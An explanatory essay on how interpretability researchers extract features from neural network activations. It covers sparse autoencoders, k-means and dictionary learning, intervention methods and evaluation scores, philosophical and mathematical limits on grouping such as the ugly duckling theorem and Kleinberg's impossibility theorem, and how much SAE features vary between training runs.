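# Choosing among equally good ways to extract features from neural network activations

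## What activations, features and dictionaries are

Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Training sets the network's parameters, often billions of them, and developers can read every number without knowing what the numbers do. Researchers therefore begin by breaking the network's internal state into parts small enough to describe, called features. Many different breakdowns fit the same data about equally well, so researchers have to choose among them. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) treats this choice as a central unsolved problem of the field and notes that nobody has a satisfying formal definition of a feature.

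### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. (The word "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta.) It turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector, and a stack of layers then revises that vector step by step, partly by drawing on the vectors at earlier positions in the text. An activation is the vector at one layer and one position. The activations at one position, layer after layer, form what Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, describe as the model's running state for that token; the usual name for it is the residual stream. In a made-up network with four numbers per position, an activation might be

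x = (0.9, −0.2, 1.4, 0.0)

Real activations have hundreds or thousands of entries. In many layers each entry is the output of one neuron, but most neurons don't stand for a single thing. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

A direction, meaning a fixed pattern across all the entries, is a better candidate. The classic evidence comes from vectors for single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen", as if one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a representation linear when every concept has its own direction and the activation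 is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present. The network can use a complicated process to work out from the text which concepts are present, as long as the last step, from concepts to activation, is a weighted sum. Some networks do not represent every concept this way, according to Sharkey's review, but there is a good deal of evidence that many concepts are represented linearly.

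A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. A network can represent more concepts than that if their directions overlap somewhat, which is called superposition. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours in two dimensions. They can be spaced evenly around a circle, with red at (1, 0), green at (−0.5, 0.87) and blue at (−0.5, −0.87). The reading for a colour is calculated by multiplying the activation by that colour's direction entry by entry and adding up the results. If only red is present, the activation is (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for red and −0.5 for each of the others. Replacing negative readings with zero, as the network component ReLU does, leaves only red. If red and green are both present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and each of them reads 0.5, so the colours are right but their strength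 is halved. If all three are present, they cancel to (0, 0) and the information is lost.

A network can store more features than it has dimensions only if few of them are present at a time. Elhage and colleagues showed that networks can learn to do this on their own during training. They trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored more than two, with some interference between them. These were toy networks with known features. Many researchers hypothesize that large language models do the same, because it would explain so much else.

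### The dictionary equation and the sparse autoencoder

If activations are sums of many directions with few present at a time, then a researcher who has only the activations can try to recover the directions. The model behind the attempt is a single equation:

x ≈ b + Dz = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Here x is the activation and b is a constant offset. D is the dictionary, a learned list of n directions d₁ to dₙ, and z holds one coefficient for each direction, nearly all of them zero. The dictionary usually has more directions than the activation has entries. Bricken and colleagues studied a layer of 512 neurons with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 directions, trained on 8 billion activations. When there are more directions than entries, countless choices of z rebuild the same x, and z can be recovered only because it is required to be mostly zero. Finding the sparsest z exactly is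 computationally intractable in general, so practical methods approximate it.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to make that guess. Its first half, the encoder, computes the coefficients in one pass:

z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

W is a learned matrix with one row for each dictionary entry, and c is a list of learned offsets that act as thresholds, so that an entry stays at zero unless the activation points far enough its way. The second half, the decoder, applies the dictionary equation to get a reconstruction x̂ = b + Dz. Training adjusts W, c, D and b together to make the following loss small on average:

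‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is proportional to the total size of the coefficients, and the number λ sets its weight. Halving a coefficient and doubling the length of its direction would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so Bricken's group fixed every direction at length one. They chose a one-pass encoder partly because it is weak for so hard a problem. A stronger algorithm might find features in the activations that the network's own layers, which are about as simple as the encoder, could not extract.

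The L1 penalty is meant to set the coefficients of absent entries to zero, but it also shrinks the coefficients of entries that are present. Suppose one direction of length one is present with a true strength of 2, and λ is 1. If its coefficient is z, the loss is (2 − z)² + z, which is smallest at z = 1.5. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoids this shrinkage with a rule called TopK, which computes all the coefficients, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. Training then minimizes reconstruction error alone, which gives z = 2 in the example. TopK also lets the researcher fix the number of active entries in advance, whereas the L1 method requires tuning λ and seeing what number results. A drawback is that every activation gets the same k, however many directions are present in it. Gao and colleagues used TopK to train a dictionary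 of 16 million entries on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used an L1 penalty to train dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million entries on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on a token. In the largest dictionary, about 65 percent of the entries were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

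### Clustering as a dictionary with one entry at a time

Clustering is older and simpler. The standard algorithm, k-means, starts with k centres placed among the activations. It assigns each activation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the activations assigned to it, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. The result is a partition, in which every activation belongs to exactly one group.

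K-means uses the same equation as dictionary learning, with a stricter constraint on z. Here b is zero, the dictionary entries are the group centres, and z contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros. The reconstruction of x is then the centre of its group, and k-means chooses centres to make the squared error small. Schnass (2014), in *Local Identification of Overcomplete Dictionaries*, calls the problem that k-means solves an extreme case of dictionary learning, in which each signal uses one entry and the coefficient must equal one. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, extend the point to most unsupervised methods in use. These methods all approximate a table of activations by coefficients times directions, and differ only in their constraints, such as directions at right angles, no negative numbers, or a limit on the number of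 non-zero coefficients.

The stricter rule prevents a partition from representing an activation as a combination of features. Suppose ordinary French text gives the activation (4, 0), English legal text gives (0, 4), and French legal text gives (4, 4). A dictionary with the directions "French" and "legal" represents the third activation as the sum of the first two. A partition with centres at (4, 0) and (0, 4) cannot do this, because (4, 4) is equally far from both and k-means has to put it in one group or the other. Recording how near the point is to each centre does not solve the problem, since (2, 2), which means a little of each, is also equally far from both. Equal distances do not show whether the text combines both features or its correct group is uncertain.

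We could add a third centre at (4, 4), but ten concepts that occur independently have 1,024 combinations, so we would need 1,024 groups where ten directions are enough. Distinguishing how strongly each concept is present would take even more groups. How much this matters for real activations depends on how often the network adds concepts together, which we can only find out by experiment.

### Interventions

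Dictionaries and partitions describe activations without changing them. To learn what effect an activation has, researchers change it partway through a run and let the remaining layers compute from the new value.

Ablation removes all or part of an activation. The crudest method overwrites the activation with zeros. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, think it slightly better to overwrite it with its average over a dataset, since zero has no special meaning inside a network. With a dictionary, one can subtract a single entry's contribution. Bricken's group did this with an entry that responds to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the entry was active. When the group removed the entry on a short Arabic passage, the model became worse at predicting every token in Arabic script and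 better at predicting the full stop.

Patching replaces an activation with one from another run. *Causal Abstraction*, a 2023 work on the theory of such experiments, calls this an interchange intervention. Lincroft and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". An experimenter saves an activation from the first run and inserts it at the same layer and position in the second. If the answer changes to "Paris", that activation was enough to produce the change. An activation can still matter if patching it changes nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda consider an output that needs two components together: restoring either one alone in a broken run has no effect, although breaking either one in a working run ruins the result. If either component would do, restoring one is enough to fix a broken run, but breaking only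 one in a working run has no effect. Patching from a working run into a broken one thus tests whether a component is sufficient, and patching in the opposite direction tests whether it is necessary.

Steering adds a direction v to the activation h, which becomes h + αv, where α is the strength. The direction may come from a dictionary, or from subtracting the average activation on one set of examples from the average on a contrasting set, a common method that *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes. Holding a dictionary entry at a high value does much the same thing. When Bricken's group held the Arabic entry at its maximum after a prompt that counted from 1 to 10, the model's continuations changed as one would expect from an entry for Arabic script.

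### The usual scores

Most comparisons of dictionaries use a few measures. Variance explained is one minus the ratio of the squared reconstruction error to the squared error of always guessing the average activation, so 100 percent is a perfect reconstruction. The three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet each reached at least 65 percent. Sparsity is measured by L0, the average number of non-zero coefficients per activation, which is always 1 for a partition. Making a dictionary sparser tends to worsen its reconstruction, and new methods are usually presented as reconstructing better at a given L0.

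The automatic interpretability score uses a second language model as a judge. In the version in *SAEBench*'s standard test suite (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), the judge reads texts on which an entry is active, writes a short description of the entry, and uses that description to predict which of a fresh set of texts will activate it. The score is the share of correct predictions. The details of the scoring matter. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An earlier version of the score gave the description "stop" high marks because it hardly penalized descriptions for being too broad.

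Reconstruction scores can also make a dictionary look better than it is. One popular score measures how much of a model's predictive ability survives when reconstructions replace its activations, compared with setting the activations to zero. Zeroing them does so much damage that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. A 16-million-entry dictionary for GPT-4 scored 98.2 percent, but with its reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing budget.

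Variance explained and L0 can both be perfect when nothing has been learned. Gao's group point out that an unlimited dictionary with one active entry at a time could keep an entry for every possible activation, which is a partition with one member per group. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested how well the scores in SAEBench separate dictionaries that differ. He trained four variants of one SAE design, each from three random starting points. Only seven of 34 scores differed between the variants by more than chance would explain. Four of those seven measured reconstruction, and automatic interpretability was not among the seven. The scores also ranked these similar dictionaries almost independently of one another, with an average rank correlation of 0.08.

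### Extracted features and model features

So far, "feature" has meant two things. An extracted feature is what a method produces, either a dictionary direction with its coefficients or a cluster. A model feature is a variable that the network uses in its later computation, if such variables exist. Some researchers call dictionary entries "latents" to keep the two apart. A method can produce an extracted feature without having found a model feature. Bricken's group acknowledge that SAE features "could in theory represent structure in the training data alone", since an SAE is trained without information about what the network does with an activation. They addressed this concern for the Arabic entry with the interventions described above. The concern is reasonable in general because the choice of texts does affect the result. Sharkey and colleagues report that SAEs trained on general web text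 tend to have no good entry for refusing a harmful request, while SAEs trained on chat transcripts do.

The French legal text shows that the scores may give little basis for choosing a dictionary. Two directions, "French" and "legal", reconstruct all three activations perfectly. So do three clusters, one each for French, legal, and French legal text. The clusters are a little sparser, with one active entry per activation against an average of one and a third, and a judge could describe either set correctly. Which set matches what the network computes depends on its next layer, which could work in either of two ways with the same activations. The directions match if the layer responds to French in one way and to legal language in another, and adds the two responses. The clusters match if it has a separate response to French legal text, unrelated to the other two.

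Real dictionaries allow far more alternatives than this. Rocchi and colleagues note that many dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations equally well, and separate training runs do produce different ones. To decide which of several equally scoring decompositions is right, researchers have looked at sparsity, agreement between independent runs, the effects of interventions, and the computation that the network's own weights carry out. Others doubt that any decomposition is right regardless of what it is used for.

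## Why similarity alone leaves many partitions open

Similarity alone does not determine how to group activations, because how similar two things are depends on which properties we count. Even if we measure similarity by distance, as k-means does, a complete table of distances does not determine where one group ends and the next begins. Philosophers and mathematicians noticed both problems well before anyone clustered the activations of a language model.

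### The ugly duckling theorem

In 1969 the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other, provided that every property counts equally. His proof treats a property as a class of objects, so being white means belonging to the class of white things. With n objects there are 2ⁿ possible classes, including the empty one, because each object can be either in or out of a class. Any two objects appear together in 2ⁿ⁻² of these classes, because each of the other n − 2 objects can still be either in or out. This number is the same for every pair, so every pair of objects shares equally many properties.

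Suppose there are three birds, the swans S and T and the duckling D. They form eight classes: the empty class, {S}, {T}, {D}, {S, T}, {S, D}, {T, D} and {S, T, D}. S and T share {S, T} and {S, T, D}, S and D share {S, D} and {S, T, D}, and T and D share {T, D} and {S, T, D}. Every pair shares two classes, which matches the formula.

Whether {S, T} or {S, D} looks like an arbitrary collection rather than a real property depends on which properties we start from. {S, T} contains the white birds. Suppose that swan S hatched first. Then {S, D} contains exactly the birds that are white if and only if they hatched first. (The duckling qualifies because it is neither white nor the first to hatch.) This sounds contrived because we started from "white" and "hatched first". If we instead called the birds in {S, D} "matched" and started from "matched" and "hatched first", we would have to define a white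 bird as one that is matched if and only if it hatched first, which is just as clumsy. The philosopher Nelson Goodman had raised the same problem with his invented word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. *Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) proves a general theorem that covers both the duckling and grue.

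Some pairs can be more similar than others only if some classes count for more. We can give each class a weight and define the similarity of two objects as the total weight of the classes they share. If {S, T} has weight 3 and every other class has weight 1, the swans score 4 and the other two pairs score 2. If {S, D} has weight 3 instead, swan S and the duckling become the most similar pair. The ranking depends on the weights, which counting shared classes does not determine.

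Simplicity is one possible source of weights. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (Imafuku, 2025) treats the length of a computer program as its energy and adds a temperature that controls how strongly length counts. At low temperature, similarity approaches a standard measure called information distance, roughly the length of the shortest program that can turn either object into the other. At high temperature, length stops mattering and all objects are equally similar again. This is a reasonable way to prefer "white" to "matched", but it does not remove the choice entirely, because a program's length depends on the programming language. In a language with "matched" as a basic term, "white" would take longer to express.

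### Similar in what respect?

Goodman's *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1970) used the same count to argue that similarity explains very little. If two things are similar whenever they share a property, everything is similar to everything. If they have to share all their properties, no two things are similar. If we compare how many properties they share, every pair shares the same number. Goodman argued that counting only important properties doesn't give a fixed answer, because importance is "a highly volatile matter, varying with every shift of context and interest". For example, at an airport check-in, a bystander may compare bags by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and a passenger by owner and destination. Similarly, a glass of water looks more like a glass of hydrochloric acid than like a glass of water with a drop of red dye, but a thirsty person needs to group the two glasses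 of water.

Saying how two things are similar removes the ambiguity, but it also makes the word "similar" redundant. Saying that two bags are similar in having the same destination just means that they have the same destination. Goodman concluded that philosophers cannot use similarity to explain why things belong together, because we need to know which properties matter before we can judge how similar things are.

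Another of his examples, which applies directly to clustering, has three discs: one half red and half blue, one half blue and half yellow, and one half yellow and half red. Any two discs share a colour, but no colour is common to all three. Written as amounts of red, blue and yellow, the discs are (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1), which are all equally far apart. A clustering method could well put them in one group, even though no single colour defines it. A dictionary with one direction per colour describes each disc correctly, using two active entries. Activations that lie close together therefore need not have a feature in common.

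Goodman did allow for fixed measures of similarity under fixed conditions. Psychologists can map hues by asking people to compare them, and if several methods yield nearly the same map, then nearness on the map is a good standard measure of similarity. He thought that such experiments create a measure rather than uncover an existing one. *Responding to the Watson-Sterkenburg debate on clustering algorithms and natural kinds* (Mollema, 2024) reports a related point by the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg, that the "real work" in clustering happens before the algorithm starts, when someone chooses how to measure distance.

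There are many reasonable ways to turn a table of distances into a partition, so the data don't determine the groups even after we have chosen which similarities to care about. If we choose to group birds by colour rather than age, for example, their colours limit which groupings are reasonable but still leave many open.

### Three conditions that cannot hold together

Kleinberg, in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* (2002), considered methods that take the distances between a set of points and return a partition of them. He proposed three conditions:

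- Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same positive number does not change the partition. It should not matter whether we measure in metres or feet.
- Richness: for every possible partition of the points, there is some table of distances for which the method returns it.
- Consistency: if we shrink distances inside the groups that the method found and stretch distances between them, the method returns the same groups again.

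No method satisfies richness, scale invariance and consistency together. Suppose one did, and apply it to four points A, B, C and D. By richness, it puts all four in one group for some table of distances, and by scale invariance we can rescale that table so that its smallest distance is 1. Consistency then requires a single group whenever all the distances are at most 1. By richness again, the method returns the pairs {A, B} and {C, D} for some other table, say one with distances of 1 inside the pairs and 10 between them. If we divide those distances by 10, scale invariance requires the same two pairs, but all the distances are now at most 1, so the method must also return a single group, which is a contradiction.

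Let A and B be 0.01 apart, C and D be 0.01 apart, and the other four distances be 1. Every distance is at most 1, so the method must return one group. If we multiply every distance by 10, the pairs are 0.1 wide and 10 apart, so the method must return two groups. But we only changed the units, so by scale invariance the answer should be the same. Other numbers in place of 1 and 10 lead to the same contradiction, because we can always make the pairs tight enough. Kleinberg's general proof uses this construction to show that a scale-invariant and consistent method can never have both a partition and a finer version of it among its possible outputs.

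Any two of the conditions are compatible. Kleinberg showed this with single linkage, which starts with every point in its own group and repeatedly joins the two groups whose closest members are nearest. If it stops at a fixed number of groups, it is scale-invariant and consistent but cannot return every partition. If it stops at a fixed distance, it satisfies richness and consistency but depends on the units. If it stops at a fixed fraction of the largest distance in the data, it satisfies scale invariance and richness but not consistency. K-means with two or more groups violates two conditions, consistency and richness, the latter because its number of groups is fixed in advance.

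### Replies to the theorem

Most critics blame the consistency condition. Ackerman and Ben-David, in *Measures of Clustering Quality* (2008), agree that a partition should not get worse when points within each group move closer together and the groups move farther apart. But such a change can make another partition even better. In their example, a permitted change arranges six groups into three obvious clumps. The six-group partition is as good as before, but three groups now describe the data better, and Kleinberg's condition forbids a method from switching to them.

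Ackerman and Ben-David instead drop the demand for a single output and score partitions. Consistency then requires only that a permitted change never worsens the original partition's score. Richness requires that every partition, apart from the trivial ones with a single group or only single-member groups, has the best score for some table of distances. They prove that the conditions are now compatible by giving a measure that meets them all, called relative margin. It divides each point's distance to its nearest centre by its distance to the next nearest, then averages these ratios. A lower average is better. Rescaling the distances leaves the ratios unchanged, and a permitted change never raises the average.

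This shows that the impossibility depends on how Kleinberg set up the problem. But many measures satisfy the conditions, so we still have to choose one, and the result does not give us one correct partition. Ackerman and Ben-David offer another measure, based on the weakest link in the chain of points that holds a group together, which suits long, thin groups better than compact ones. They also warn against using the k-means error as the score, because splitting groups further tends to lower it. It is useful only for comparing partitions with the same number of groups.

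Cohen-Addad, Kanade and Mallmann-Trenn, in *Clustering Redemption Beyond the Impossibility of Kleinberg's Axioms* (2018), find this reply too weak because it lets the best partition change after any permitted change to the distances. They require the partition to stay the same as long as the natural number of groups does. They take that number to be the k for which going from k − 1 groups to k reduces the error by the largest factor. Single linkage always satisfies the revised conditions, and k-means does so on data with clear groups of similar size, where every point is more than 5.3 times closer to its own centre than to any other. *An Axiomatic Definition of Hierarchical Clustering* (2024) notes that fixing the number of groups in advance also removes the conflict. The impossibility proof needs both a partition and a finer version of it, and the finer version always has more groups.

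A hierarchy of nested groups also avoids the problem, because it can contain both a large group and its subgroups. Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*, prove that hierarchical versions of the three conditions are compatible. Infinitely many methods satisfy them, and many pairs of these methods return groups that could not all belong to a single hierarchy. For one set of distances among five points, single linkage returns three nested groups larger than a single point and smaller than the whole set, while a stricter method that also satisfies the conditions returns none. All these methods recover groups that are far enough apart relative to their size, but the required separation depends on the method.

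I would not read Kleinberg's theorem as showing that clustering is hopeless.

The impossibility theorem for clustering shows that no single method behaves well on every possible table of distances, but reasonable methods agree on data with widely separated groups. Whether activations form such groups depends on the neural network, and a theorem about clustering can't establish it.

### Colour or shape

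A small example makes the remaining freedom concrete. Four objects, a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle, produce activations with two numbers each. The first number is 1 for red and −1 for blue, and the second is 1 for squares and −1 for circles:

- red square (1, 1)
- red circle (1, −1)
- blue square (−1, 1)
- blue circle (−1, −1)

Suppose we want two groups. Splitting by colour puts the centres at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Every point is then at distance 1 from its centre, so the total squared error is 4. Splitting by shape puts the centres at (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the error is again 4. The diagonal split pairs the red square with the blue circle and the red circle with the blue square. Both centres are then at (0, 0), and the error is 8, the same as leaving all four points in one group. Separating one point from the other three gives about 5.3. Some partitions are therefore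 worse than others, but colour and shape tie for the best.

The partition k-means returns depends on its initial centres. If they are the red square and the blue square, each circle is nearer to the square of its own colour, so the algorithm splits the objects by colour and stops. If they are the red square and the red circle, it splits the objects by shape. Both results would be the same with a thousand copies of each object.

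A better quality measure would not help either. Swapping the red circle with the blue square keeps all the distances the same but turns the colour split into the shape split. Ackerman and Ben-David require a quality measure to ignore the identity of the points, so any measure that meets their conditions must give the two splits the same score. A hierarchy cannot contain both splits, because the red objects and the squares overlap without either group containing the other. By the same symmetry, none of the methods that Kuroda and colleagues study can return either split. Changing the number of groups does not help. The lowest possible error halves from 8 with one group to 4 with two, and halves again to 2 with three, so the rule that Cohen-Addad and colleagues use to find the natural number of groups also ties, between two and three.

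Real data will rarely be this symmetrical, but what breaks the tie may have little to do with what the network computes. Suppose we double the colour number in every activation. The colour split still has an error of 4, but the error of the shape split rises to 16, so k-means now favours the colour split. Yet if the next layer simply multiplies activations by weights, we can halve the weights on that number and leave the network's outputs exactly the same. The frequency of each colour can also break the tie. If, with the original activations, 90 percent of the objects are red and half of each colour are squares, the average squared error is 1 for the colour split and 0.36 for the shape split. K-means would then favour the shape split, only because colour varies less. An experimenter could get a different kind of evidence by changing the colour and shape numbers separately and seeing which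 of them alters the output.

### Combined or separate dictionary entries

A dictionary can represent colour and shape at once, but we still have to choose whether its entries stand for single properties or combinations. With two colours, two shapes and non-negative coefficients, we could use four separate entries (red, blue, square and circle), with two active per object. We could also use four combined entries, one for each kind of object, with one active per object. Both dictionaries are the same size and reconstruct every activation perfectly, so if we prefer fewer active entries, we should choose the combinations.

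With ten colours and ten shapes, the dictionaries differ in size. Suppose that each colour and each shape has its own direction of length one, all at right angles, and that each activation is the sum of one colour direction and one shape direction. The dictionaries then compare as follows:

| | Separate entries | Combined entries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entries in the dictionary | 20 | 100 |
| Active entries per activation | 2 | 1 |
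| Sum of coefficients (L1) | 2 | 1.41 |
| Squared reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

The sum of two such directions has length √2, or about 1.41, so a combined entry of length one needs a coefficient of 1.41. An L1 penalty is lower for the combined dictionary, even though the activations were built by adding separate colours and shapes.

Which dictionary is better depends on how we weigh size against sparsity. If we penalize each entry in the dictionary by a and each active entry by b, the total penalty is 20a + 2b for the separate dictionary and 100a + b for the combined one. The separate dictionary is better when b is less than 80a, and the combined one when b is more. If the training objective doesn't penalize extra entries, a is zero, and the combined dictionary is always better as long as there is room for 100 entries. With room for only 20, a combined dictionary would leave out 80 of the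 100 kinds of object. With room for 50, the best dictionary under an L1 penalty is a mixture of the 20 separate entries, which cover everything, and 30 entries for the most common combinations.

Counting bits is one way to weigh dictionary size against the number of active entries. Choosing one of the combined dictionary's 100 entries takes 6.6 bits, and choosing two of the separate dictionary's 20 takes 7.6, so the combined dictionary saves about one bit per activation. However, if we store each direction as 20 numbers of 16 bits, the combined dictionary takes 25,600 more bits to store, so it only saves bits overall after about 28,000 activations. But if our code uses the fact that each activation has exactly one colour and one shape, choosing the two entries takes 6.6 bits as well, and the separate dictionary needs fewer bits in total however much data we have. So even the bit count depends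 on what we assume about the data.

New combinations provide somewhat better evidence. If the training data contain no green triangles, the separate dictionary can still reconstruct the activation for one from "green" and "triangle". The combined dictionary, using its nearest single entry, misses three quarters of the activation's squared length. A test on unseen combinations would favour the separate dictionary and show that colours and shapes add up in the activations. But as with the French legal text, later layers might respond to each combination in its own way.

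### What is impossible without built-in assumptions

Before sparse autoencoders became popular, many researchers tried to train networks whose internal variables each tracked one property of the data, such as the colour, shape or position of an object in an image. They called such representations disentangled. Most hoped to learn them without labels. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible in general.

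Their theorem assumes that each observation x depends on several hidden factors z₁, …, z_d, where d is at least 2. The factors vary continuously and independently of one another. The theorem states that there are infinitely many ways to transform these factors into new ones, without losing information, such that

- the new factors have exactly the same joint distribution as the old ones, and
- almost everywhere, a small change in any one of the old factors changes every one of the new ones.

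The simplest case is two independent factors that each follow the standard bell curve. We can define new factors u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2, which turns the axes by 45 degrees. The cloud of points is round, so it looks the same after the turn, and u and v are also independent and follow the standard bell curve. If z₁ is colour and z₂ is shape, u and v each mix the two, yet a world in which u and v are the real factors would produce exactly the same images. For factors with other distributions, we can first stretch each one until it follows a bell curve, then turn the axes and undo the stretching.

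Suppose a method finds a representation that separates z₁ from z₂. In the world where u and v are the real factors, the method would receive the same observations and return the same representation, which would be entangled there. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the result holds even with infinite data, because the two worlds have the same distribution of observations, not just the same sample.

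The theorem rules out a method that recovers the factors from unlabelled observations alone, whatever process produced them. A method could still succeed on a particular kind of data. As Locatello and colleagues stress, real data may have structure that a method can exploit, but the method then needs a built-in preference for certain solutions, and this preference must suit the data. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to the four coloured shapes, whose factors take only two values each, or to dictionary coefficients that are exactly zero most of the time. Dictionary learning further assumes that activations are weighted sums of directions. This assumption is not enough by itself, since u and v are weighted sums too, but it can be enough when combined with others. For example, a classical result shows that researchers can recover independent factors from linear mixtures if the factors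 do not follow bell curves, and sparsity can also make recovery possible under suitable conditions.

A theorem about all possible data might matter little in practice, so Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images, using six methods, six settings of each method's main parameter and 50 seeds. The factors behind the images were known, so they could check how well each model separated them. The seed and the parameter setting seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Some runs did separate the factors well, but they found no reliable way to identify those runs without using the labels.

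## How far extracted features differ between runs and settings

The random seed strongly affected the image models that Locatello's group trained, and it also affects sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Two SAEs trained on the same activations in the same order, with the same settings but different seeds, can share fewer than half their dictionary entries. Dictionaries of different sizes differ in further ways. Any view about which features are right has to account for these differences.

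### Matching the entries of two dictionaries

A dictionary's entries are in no particular order. Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that shuffling them, along with the corresponding rows of the encoder, would not change what the SAE computes. Before comparing features between two runs, we therefore have to work out which entries correspond, since entry 500 in one run need not match entry 500 in the other.

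Paulo and Belrose find the correspondence with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems such as giving each worker one job. It pairs every entry in one dictionary with exactly one entry in the other, and makes the sum of the cosines as large as possible. Suppose that dictionaries A and B have three entries each, with these decoder cosines:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
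| A1 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

If we matched each entry in A to its nearest entry in B, A1 and A2 would both match B1. The Hungarian algorithm instead pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total similarity of 2.10, and no other one-to-one pairing has a higher total. A3 is paired with B3 mainly because nothing else is left, so being paired is weak evidence that two entries represent the same thing. Researchers therefore count a pair as shared only if its similarity meets a threshold, usually 0.7. Two of the three pairs meet it, so the sharing rate is two thirds. With a threshold of 0.8, it would be one third.

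A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. This is much closer than chance would usually produce, because two random directions in a space of several hundred dimensions are almost always close to a right angle. Paulo and Belrose run the algorithm once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder's rows, and count an entry as shared only if both pairings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. In an earlier blog post on the same experiments, their research group, EleutherAI, explained that this threshold excludes over 99 percent of the entries whose two pairings disagree. The pairs also fall into two groups, one of close matches and one of nearly unrelated entries, so a cut-off between them is reasonable.

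The procedure took eight hours and more than 300 gigabytes of memory at 131,000 entries, and doubling the number of entries multiplies the time by about eight. A faster measure averages each entry's cosine with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, even if two entries have the same neighbour. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports this average, the fraction of entries whose cosine with their nearest neighbour is above 0.7, and the strict count that Paulo and Belrose use. For Paulo and Belrose's own dictionaries, using nearest neighbours instead of the Hungarian pairing barely changed the sharing rate. Papers report both average cosines and sharing rates, but an average cosine of 0.7 does not mean that 70 percent of entries are shared.

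### Runs that differ only in their seed

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs on the output of one layer of Pythia-160M, an open language model. Each dictionary had 32,768 entries, and both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The sharing rate was 42 percent, compared with 30 percent for dictionaries of 131,000 entries on the larger model Llama 3 8B. The two runs in each pair had the same number of active entries per activation, so sparsity was no reason to prefer either. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, since the earlier post reported 53 percent for the same model, layer and dictionary size as the 42 percent result.

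Training more SAEs only slowly reduces the share of entries that have no counterpart in another run. With nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35 percent of the entries in an average run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline much better than one that continues to zero, so some entries would probably remain unmatched no matter how many runs were added. The entries that were active least often tended to be unmatched, but many unmatched entries were active more often than entries that all nine runs shared.

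Many of the entries with no counterpart in another run were easy to describe, so they were not all noise. Entries that appeared in more runs did get better descriptions on average when a language model wrote and tested them. One run had an unshared entry for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted where it was active with 86.5 percent accuracy, against 50 percent for guessing. The algorithm paired it with an entry in the other run, but the cosine between the two was only 0.10. That second entry's description, which was about short strings of characters inside longer words, was 56 percent accurate. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE would probably never have seen the Supreme Court entry, and that SAE's scores would not have shown that it was missing.

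The sharing rate also depends on the settings. It fell when Paulo and Belrose made the dictionary larger or allowed more active entries, and it rose with longer training. On GPT-2, an older model from OpenAI, SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs did, even at similar sparsity. This partly explains an apparent contradiction in the literature. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries of equal size on GPT-2 and found a close match for 94 percent of entries. Paulo and Belrose attribute the difference to the L1 penalty and smaller dictionaries used in that study. L1 and TopK are both ways of encouraging sparsity, and the higher agreement with L1 doesn't show that its features are more accurate, because a method can produce the same error in every run.

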